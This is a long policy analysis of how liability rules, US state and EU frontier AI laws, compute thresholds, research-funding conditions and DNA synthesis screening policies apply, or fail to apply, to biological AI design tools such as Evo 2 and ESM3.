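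Supporters can reply that protection should depend on results and expire unless legislators renew it. Such conditions help if someone can check them. A law could cover only the version of a tool that the evaluator tested, and only against claims about the dangers the evaluator looked for. It could also require insurance, as the SAFETY Act does, or pay victims from a compensation fund. But no condition can fix a standard that measures the wrong thing, and there is still no accepted test of how much a biological design tool would help an attacker.

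An expiry date on legal protection works well for a tool on the developer's servers, because the developer can improve the safeguards or shut the tool down if the protection lapses. The developer can do neither once the weights are public. A law would then have to protect the developer indefinitely for a model it released years ago, or expose it to claims over copies it can't recall. The SAFETY Act takes the first approach, with protection that normally lasts five to eight years but continues afterwards for products sold during that time. Exposing developers to such claims would be better for high-concern biological tools, because it would give them a reason to keep control of the tools.

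Temporary protection also tends to last. Congress first passed the Price-Anderson Act's nuclear liability rules for ten years, and has since extended them to 2065. But a developer deciding whether to commission a test needs to know that the protection will still exist when a family sues, and short renewals make that uncertain. The 2015 cybersecurity law was due to expire in September 2025, and SC Media's *Expiration of CISA 2015 would undermine AI action plan* warned that companies would lose protections they relied on to share threat information quickly. The law lapsed for about six weeks before Congress revived it, and in November 2026 it was again a month from expiring.

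For now, the strongest case is for a narrow evidence shield, which would limit the use of test results in lawsuits against large AI companies, but only if they fix the problems an independent tester finds. This would remove much of the legal risk of testing while still allowing victims to sue. Small developers would gain more from free testing because they face so little liability.

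## Legal duties on AI developers and the biological tools they leave out

A legal duty applies to every developer within its scope, including those that don't fear a lawsuit and have no use for a safe harbour. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to examine whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. Legislators wrote these laws for the largest general-purpose models, and none of the laws covers Evo 2 or ESM3, two of the largest biological AI tools.

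### What the laws require

The three state laws share most of their wording, which comes from California's SB 53. AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law deals with "catastrophic risk", which in biology means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help with a weapon and so contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

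Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for such risks, which abilities would worry them and how they would respond. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

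SB 53 lets each developer set its own safety standard. The company decides which abilities count as dangerous, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. A company can therefore reduce its exposure to penalties by committing to less. It can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law bans the release of a dangerous model only if the company's own framework does.

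The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to it. An agent that chose a protein design tool, prepared the input and interpreted the output would probably have contributed materially. If an expert did all that and the agent only started the program, the agent's developer could argue that the agent did not materially contribute, and the law would place no duty on the design tool's developer.

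New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay its running costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask these companies for more detail about biological risks without a new law.

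Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of AI developers. The text legislators debated before the signing, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to have access to expertise in frontier model safety. It also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result.

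The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to test what the model can do, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditor can, however, read the unredacted risk assessments, which is useful in biology because a developer has good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous ability out of a public report. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft of California's bill would also have required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Audits under the state's later law, SB 813, are voluntary.

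The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detailed rules. Signatories must always assess four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and they may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show the European Commission that it meets the same legal duties another way.

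| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status at the end of 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
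| Independent check | Outside evaluation, with exceptions, under the code | None required | None required | Annual audit |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes, through the EU's general whistleblower law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

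The Illinois penalty figures come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties, and the Daily Herald reported that an amendment ruled out lawsuits by private citizens under the Act. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

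These fines are small for the companies that could face them. The safeguard in the earlier example costs $2 million a year, so a company that promised it in its framework and then left it out would save more than the $1 million California could fine it for the violation. The attorney general might find several violations, and a broken promise could help victims' families prove negligence, since SB 53 leaves their other legal rights intact. The EU's maximum fine is still a much greater threat, at $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

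Leaving the three states would cost a company much more than complying. Lawmakers estimate that the states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

### Protection for employees who report a danger

Whistleblowers, who report danger or wrongdoing inside their organisation, matter a great deal under these laws, because a regulator that mostly reads a company's own summaries will struggle to notice what the company left out.

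SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

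California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel, the monthly updates and the quarterly summaries for directors that Illinois requires, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as improvements on California's rules. The two states therefore seem to offer much the same protection. New York's law has no equivalent, though earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

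California's protection covers dangers from foundation models of any size if the employer has trained, or started training, at least one model above the law's compute threshold. A safety researcher at a large AI company could therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models. A researcher in a university group has much less protection. California's general whistleblower law covers people who report a suspected breach of the law, but a postdoctoral researcher who thinks her group's protein model is too dangerous to publish usually has no breach to report, because no law requires the group to test it. An anonymous reporting channel also wouldn't hide her identity for long in a group of four people.

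### Which models cross the thresholds

All these laws rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and language models have generally become more capable with more of it. The state laws also apply only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

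| Rule | Type of model | Training compute (operations) | Developer's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | General-purpose | More than 10²³, as a guide | Any |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | General-purpose | More than 10²⁵, or designated by the Commission | Any |
| California, New York and Illinois, basic duties | Foundation model | More than 10²⁶ | Any |
| California, New York and Illinois, main duties | Foundation model | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million |
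| US executive order, 2023–2025 | Potentially dangerous foundation model | More than 10²⁶ | Any |
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | Trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ | Any |

EvolutionaryScale reports using 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train the largest version of ESM3, its model for generating protein sequences and structures. A common rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data, gives a good estimate for Evo 2. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion DNA bases, which makes roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The same method gives about 7 × 10²² for the largest version of ESM-2, the protein model that many other developers have adapted.

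| Tool | Training compute (operations) | Above the old US biological threshold of 10²³? | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ | Share of the states' 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 22% | 2.2% |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 11% | 1.1% |
| ESM-2 | 7 × 10²² | No | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | No | 0.004% | 0.0004% |

The figure for RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein structures, comes from *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023).

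A successor to Evo 2 could exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold with about five times as much compute, but the Act would probably still not cover it. The Commission's guidance treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 easily meets the compute test, but it produces DNA sequences instead of these outputs. The Commission can impose the systemic-risk duties on a model below the threshold, but only if that model is general-purpose. The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

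The states' definition leaves more room to argue that Evo 2 fits, because its developers call it a foundation model and people use it for many tasks within biology. But the main duties would apply only if a successor used about 45 times as much compute and its developer had more than $500 million in revenue. The Arc Institute, a non-profit, built Evo 2 with partners including Nvidia, so a much larger joint project would raise the question of whose revenue counts. New York also exempts academic research at the state's own accredited colleges and universities, whatever the size of the model.

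California's legislators knew about this gap. They wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Amendments narrowed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. Its instructions are to keep them focused on the frontier and on well-resourced developers, so these reviews are unlikely to extend the law to a small protein tool.

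The laws do cover some biological risk from AI agents. If a company must assess a general-purpose model that can operate Evo 2, a competent assessment should include what the model can do with Evo 2. That gives the company a reason to limit its agent, though an expert could still run Evo 2 without an agent.

### The biological threshold in the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for most AI models and 10²³, a thousand times lower, for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with models above these thresholds had to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out.

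If the order had survived, both Evo 2 and the largest ESM3 model would have exceeded the lower threshold. Evo 2 might still have been exempt, because the reporting duty applied only to companies and its developer, the Arc Institute, isn't one. The order also didn't let the government block a release based on a report. The main benefit would have been that officials knew which large biological models were coming and whether anyone had tested them.

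Even the lower threshold missed small specialised tools such as RoseTTAFold, which used at most a 270th of the compute needed to cross it. Moulange and colleagues calculated that training RoseTTAFold took four weeks on eight graphics processors and would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. GPT-4 reportedly cost $63 million to train. Lowering the threshold far enough to include RoseTTAFold would also bring in a vast number of harmless models, in biology and elsewhere, unless the law excluded them some other way.

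### Whether to require evaluation of advanced biological models

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues make the best-known case for closing this gap in *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, 2024). They argue that governments should require an independent evaluation of the most advanced biological models before release. They point out that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect patients in clinical trials or to handle live Ebola virus safely. Developers of biological models face pressure to publish quickly, often lack biosecurity expertise, and have no standard method for assessing risk.

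Under one proposal, a US federal agency would review a narrow class of models, whether or not the government had funded them. Evaluators would look for abilities that could contribute substantially to a major epidemic. Testing for these directly could be dangerous, so evaluators could sometimes use harmless stand-ins. Officials would decide before the tests which results should cause concern. Afterwards, they would favour openness by default, but could restrict access or require the developer to keep the model on a controlled server.

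The proposal has two tests for which models to review. One covers models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large amounts of compute; the article's example is 10²⁶ operations. No biological AI tool in the table comes close to that number. The article attributes it to the 2023 executive order, but the order's threshold for biological sequence models was a thousand times lower. With a cut-off of 10²⁶, a regulator would have had no authority over Evo 2 based on its size.

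The other test is much more useful. It covers models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that isn't widely available, such as new measurements linking viruses' genetic sequences to their capacity for pandemic spread. A developer knows what data it plans to use before training starts, so it could find out early whether it needed a review. The rule would also exempt most protein tools. But it depends on someone keeping a list of sensitive data, and on that data staying hard to get. A dangerous model trained entirely on public data could escape both tests.

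Moulange and colleagues explain why rules designed for large AI companies don't suit these tools. A regulator can easily find the few companies able to train a model like GPT-4, but would struggle to keep track of university groups and start-ups around the world, some of which could move to countries with looser rules. Small groups also have less money for security and paperwork, so a duty that a large company would barely notice could stop useful research at a university.

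Suppose an evaluation costs $200,000. That is about 0.3% of the reported cost of training GPT-4, but 20 times the cost of training RoseTTAFold. A university group asked to pay for it might abandon the project or post the model without telling anyone. A compulsory evaluation therefore needs public funding, at least for academic developers. Bloomfield and colleagues say the review process should be funded well enough to move quickly, but they don't say what each review would cost.

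The two papers agree more than they appear to. Moulange and colleagues list tests for dangerous abilities among their seven most promising measures, and suggest that governments could license the training or release of high-risk models. They object to using compute or the developer's size to decide who has which duties. A duty based on sensitive data avoids much of that objection. It could also apply to any tool that an official assessment had already judged dangerous, such as those rated Red in the Global Risk Index, though many would already be in circulation by then.

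Enforcement would be easier for large biological models than for small ones. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications describing biological models and found that 58% had at least one American author. Of the 20 models that used the most compute, 18 involved an American author. A US law could therefore have reached most of the leading developers in 2024, but it would have had much less influence over someone training a small model with $10,000 and the right data.

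The evaluation is the harder problem because there is no accepted test. A law that required every developer to pass one now would produce paperwork or arbitrary decisions. A government could start by requiring developers of models trained on sensitive data to notify an agency before release and to let its experts examine the model. The agency could use what it learned to write the test, and only then gain the power to block a release. Until then, a developer could release a dangerous model, unless the agency had an emergency power to block the clearest cases.

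### What followed voluntary promises

In March 2024, scientists who design proteins with AI published community commitments called Responsible AI x Biodesign. Signatories promised to develop evaluations for dangerous abilities, run them before releasing models, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They also agreed that developers should limit access to systems with meaningful, unresolved risks.

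Epoch AI surveyed relevant models released since September 2024 and reported in February 2026 that only 2.3% had a documented test for dangerous abilities before release. The commitments therefore hadn't made testing normal across the field. This doesn't prove that signatories broke their promises, since Epoch AI didn't separate their models from everyone else's, and many of the models were probably harmless.

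Some leading developers took precautions. EvolutionaryScale filtered viruses and toxins out of the training data for the small open version of ESM3, and kept the largest version on its own servers. The Arc Institute had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the original Evo's training data before the commitments existed, so it might have done the same for Evo 2 without them. Bloomfield and colleagues report that other scientists retrained the original Evo on viruses that infect humans within weeks of its release. Those viruses were from a harmless family, but retraining the model didn't require the developers' permission.

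The commitments give researchers who want to be careful a shared standard and a reason to ask colleagues why they skipped a test. But they don't make signatories accountable, because nobody outside the group checks whether a signatory has evaluated its model, and one that hasn't faces no consequences unless its peers notice and care.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more powerful signatories, but it is also voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for oversight.

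The accord could cover some tools that the state laws miss, because it applies to companies rather than to models above a certain size. Google's DeepMind makes AlphaFold, and Nvidia helped to build Evo 2. No American law currently requires auditors to examine how either company decides to release a biological model. Whether auditors under the accord will look at biology at all depends on what the companies ask them to examine. At the end of 2026 the accord was only three months old, so it had not yet been through a full cycle of annual audits.

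### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

The US government has already restricted a model, although no law set a safety test for it. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic temporarily withdrew the model for everyone.

The episode shows that officials can act quickly when a company controls its model, but it also shows the problems with acting without a settled procedure. The law defined no test that Anthropic could have passed before release to avoid the order. Nationality is also a poor guide to risk, since an American can misuse a model and a foreign scientist can use it to develop a vaccine. Checking every user's nationality within 90 minutes would have been nearly impossible, which probably explains why a restriction on some users became a shutdown for everyone.

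A better procedure would set the test in advance, give the developer time to fix a problem, and limit any emergency order to a few days unless officials could justify extending it. If the developer can separate the dangerous ability from the rest of the model, officials could then restrict only that ability, so a hospital using the same system to summarise patient records would not lose access because of a problem with virology.

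The same order would have had almost no effect on Evo 2, because its weights are already public. An emergency power that works only on hosted models also gives developers who fear it another reason to publish their weights. For biological tools, any power to restrict a model has to apply before release.

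## Conditions attached to public research funding

Universities produce most publicly documented biological AI tools, and the laws on frontier models do not cover these tools. But most universities depend on public grants, so a government can make safety rules a condition of funding without first passing a law that covers every laboratory. The United States issued two such rules in 2026. One limits where grant recipients can buy synthetic DNA, and the other bans funding for certain experiments on pathogens. Neither rule sets safety conditions for releasing an AI model.

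### How a grant condition works

A funding agency writes its rules into the terms of each award. The university accepts the terms and certifies that it follows the rules. If the university breaks a rule, the agency can suspend or end the grant, and sometimes bar the university from receiving new ones.

A false certification can also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government. A defendant found liable can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If a university lied to win a $2 million grant and a court treated the whole sum as lost, the university could owe $6 million plus penalties. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

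The Act also bars employers from punishing employees who try to stop such fraud. This could protect the postdoctoral researcher who is worried about her group's protein model if she reported her university for falsely certifying that the group had done a safety assessment required by the grant.

To win, the government must show that the false statement was material, meaning it could have influenced the decision to pay. Both 2026 policies try to settle this in advance by labeling compliance a condition of payment. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label helps but isn't decisive, and that it also matters whether the government kept paying after it learned of violations. An agency that routinely ignored breaches would therefore weaken later lawsuits. The university must also have acted knowingly, which includes reckless disregard for the truth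 but not an honest mistake about a vague rule.

The Justice Department has signalled that it wants to use the False Claims Act more. Krueger, Noller and Sweet (2026) report in *DOJ's Policy Revival Gives FCA Defendants Fresh Leverage* that the department revised its manual in September to strengthen enforcement.

### The 2024 framework and suppliers' own attestations

Screening of DNA orders was at first voluntary for suppliers. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s.

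A gene supplier that screens orders has higher costs than one that doesn't. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the radio station KBIA that making genes keeps getting cheaper while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, because a highly paid employee has to investigate every close match. She wanted all federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, which would make screening a commercial advantage.

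President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used conditions on research funding to encourage screening of synthetic DNA orders. The White House said these conditions would create "powerful incentives" to screen, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create biothreats*. The government published the resulting framework in April 2024, and parts of it took effect on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Researchers spending federal life sciences money had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers qualified by stating that they followed it, and they could choose their own screening software.

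Public evidence of compliance consists mainly of these statements. The Johns Hopkins centre compiled a list of suppliers that had made them, and some companies posted notices for customers, such as Eurofins Genomics's *us framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance*. The list doesn't show whether suppliers complied or how often grant recipients bought from suppliers not on it. Gammack, an executive of a DNA supplier, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the industry's voluntary screening is "largely an honor system" and that companies that skip it may win the order.

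The framework also had little time to work. On 5 May 2025, nine days after it took effect, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, from 13 October 2026, suppliers were due to start detecting sequences with dangerous functions, even those that don't resemble a listed pathogen. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised. Suppliers could attest that they met the new standard, but their customers would have had no clear way to judge what that meant.

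### The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it in detail. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". They will also have to buy benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory, only from these suppliers.

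To qualify as an Adherent Supplier, a company must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of Adherent Suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff. Universities will then be able to check a supplier before ordering.

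| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier screens | Supplier's own statement | Supplier uses a NIST-verified screener and appears on a federal list |
| Length screened | Each 200-nucleotide stretch, with a stricter rule from October 2026 | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides |
| Choice of screening software | Supplier decides | Only software or services that NIST has verified |
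| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on their sale | Machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

The records could help after an outbreak as well as before one. If the technician in the hypothetical claim had ordered the DNA from an Adherent Supplier, investigators could look for the order years later.

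The new rule may also cover more purchases. The old framework applied only to purchases made with federal life sciences money, so a laboratory could use a private donation to buy from a supplier that didn't screen. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged the government in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) to cover whole institutions and all federal research funding. NTI and CITI Program describe the new duty as applying to funding recipients, which suggests that it covers what they buy with other money. It still depends on life sciences funding, so an institution that receives only federal physics grants would not be covered.

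A funding condition on DNA buyers influences suppliers only as much as they depend on those buyers. If screening costs a supplier $500,000 a year, it will screen to keep federally funded laboratories that bring in $2 million in annual profit. If those laboratories bring in only $100,000, the supplier will make more by losing them and selling unscreened DNA to everyone else. Bills in Congress would also cover private buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could still spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

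### Objections to the policy and the lack of money for NIST

Biosecurity experts have cautiously welcomed the policy. 王 (2026) describes their main reservations in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finds some key wording vague and objects that fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides escape screening. He also expects much extra work for universities' biosafety officers. Gronvall worries about benchtop machines that laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but doesn't require them to.

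The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, ending in October 2027. By then, NIST has to write the standards, maintain a list of sequences of concern and test whether screeners and suppliers can catch them. NTI notes that these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

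The scheme depends on NIST, which already had a programme on screening standards and whose benchmarks Hopkins describes as maturing. If NIST hasn't verified any screeners by the deadline, no supplier can qualify, and universities will have nowhere to buy DNA. The government would then have to delay the rule or go back to trusting suppliers' statements. Congress could avoid this by giving NIST a dedicated budget.

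### How much the threat of losing funding deters

NSTM-6 carries much larger penalties than most laws on AI developers. According to NTI, a violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years without new federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

Suppose a university receives $300 million a year in federal funding and would spend $200,000 a year on complying with the policy. If a violation would cost it one year's funding, compliance is cheaper whenever

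*p* × $300 million > $200,000,

where *p* is the yearly chance that officials catch the violation and impose the penalty. That means any chance above about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500.

| What the violator would lose | Chance of punishment that makes compliance worthwhile |
|---|---|
| One $2 million grant | 10% |
| One year's federal funding, $300 million | 0.067% |
| Five years' federal funding, $1.5 billion | 0.013% |
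| Nothing, because the laboratory is privately funded | None is high enough |

A privately funded laboratory has no federal grant to lose, so the condition does not deter it, even if officials are certain to notice a violation. It may have other reasons to use a careful supplier, such as its reputation or fear of a lawsuit.

A scientist who wants cheap DNA quickly may not think about how the penalty would affect her employer's $300 million, but the university does, so it has a reason to block purchases from unlisted suppliers in its ordering system. That would be easier than persuading every scientist to check the list, but it would miss DNA that a collaborator brings in from outside.

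### Whether the government would carry out the threat

A $300 million penalty does not deter universities if they think officials will never impose it. Cutting off a major university's funding would stop cancer trials and put thousands of uninvolved people out of work, so officials have good reasons to choose a lesser penalty.

Officials don't have to withdraw funding often for the threat to work. If the university has a 5% chance of being caught breaking the conditions, compliance is worthwhile as long as officials would withdraw a year's funding in more than 1 in 75 of the cases they catch. But the university must believe that they might do so, and the evidence from past cases is mixed.

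The closest examples come from research in Wuhan, China. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, passed US grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. American health officials concluded that one experiment had probably broken a grant condition on viral growth, and the institute didn't supply the laboratory records they requested. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. In January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five years, citing failures in monitoring and reporting. EcoHealth had disputed the allegations. These sanctions were severe, but they came years after the experiments, and neither organisation was a large American university.

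Officials have usually been gentler with universities. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended Texas A&M's work on certain dangerous pathogens after the university failed to report infections promptly. Texas A&M later paid a $1 million fine. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins, regulators suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people, but they began lifting the suspension within days. That case concerned patient safety, but it shows that officials will briefly stop work across a whole institution.

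The False Claims Act may be a more credible threat. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified research data to win and keep federal grants. The former employee who brought the case received $33.75 million. A $200,000 compliance programme would be worthwhile if the chance of having to pay a $112.5 million settlement exceeded 0.18%. Falsified data plainly affects what the government is paying for, but it might be harder to prove that one unscreened DNA order does.

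In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard in a dispute over antisemitism and university governance. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September, and the government appealed. Universities now have more reason to believe that officials will withdraw large sums, but also to fear that officials will use a safety rule as a pretext. Smaller penalties that follow a set procedure, such as losing the grant involved, would reduce that fear, but as the table shows, they would need a much higher chance of detection to deter violations.

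### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The second policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. The ban also covers research that carries a substantial risk of such a result. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy focuses on the possible consequences.

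The government also won't fund life sciences research in designated countries of concern, or research in other foreign countries by designated institutions or individuals. Other foreign projects that could pose a threat need an assessment of the risk and of the institution's oversight.

Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the work could fall under the gain-of-function rules. If it could, she and a committee of at least five experts at her institution weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund it, a single national review body examines the full assessment and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. A researcher whose funded work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

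The weak point is the researcher's first statement, because a project she declares harmless may never reach the national body. That body can therefore audit up to 25% of such statements each year. If it audited that many and recognised only one in ten of the false statements it checked, a researcher who lied would have a 2.5% chance of being caught. Under the earlier assumptions, that is far more than enough to make honesty worthwhile for her university, provided officials would impose the full penalty.

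Researchers who violate the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research can lose their current funding and their eligibility for future funding for up to five years. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said that funders as well as researchers would be held accountable, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Agencies must keep records for audits and report to the White House every year, but the policy sets no penalty for an agency that approves a banned project.

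The policy has some influence over privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report any privately funded research that meets the policy's definitions. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although failing to do so may affect their chances of getting it later. That warning could influence a start-up that hopes for a government contract, but not a laboratory that never expects to apply for federal money.

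Deciding what the ban covers will be difficult. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result is banned, while research that could "potentially" produce one needs review. Two honest committees could classify the same experiment differently. A cautious university might abandon useful work to avoid violating the ban. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

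The timetable is also unclear, because one part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which ended on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, which runs to 16 January 2027.

### Whether the July policy covers AI models

The ban doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including building AI models or using them to design new biological agents, unless a designated foreign country, institution or person is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or alter the agent in a laboratory, even if a computer produced the design.

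For computational work, the policy distinguishes projects by who is involved and where, rather than by what the model can do. A federal agency could pay an American group to train a model that designs more transmissible viruses, as long as nobody planned to make them, but it could not pay for a harmless protein model built in a country of concern. If the American group then published its model's weights, a laboratory with no federal funding could download the model and make the viruses it designs.

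There is a reasonable case for treating computation more leniently. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, many designs fail in the laboratory, and a ban on modelling dangerous mutations could stop scientists from predicting which natural strains to prepare for. But the exemption covers publication as well as private study. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but the policy doesn't give the group power to stop a release.

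### Extending grant conditions to biological AI tools

Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research (research that could be used for good or harm) should reflect the risks of AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises their proposal, in which they also recognise the benefits of genetically modifying viruses. The government could apply the idea to AI tools by adding a condition to research grants that governs how the tools are released.

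Under such a condition, every applicant planning to build a biological AI tool would answer a few questions about the tool's training data, abilities and release. Most would have to do nothing more. If the answers raised concerns, the funder would pay for an evaluation, and the applicant could not publish the weights until the funder approved the release plan. RAND's planned risk calculator could supply the questions, and the funder could require applicants to submit their results and penalise false ones.

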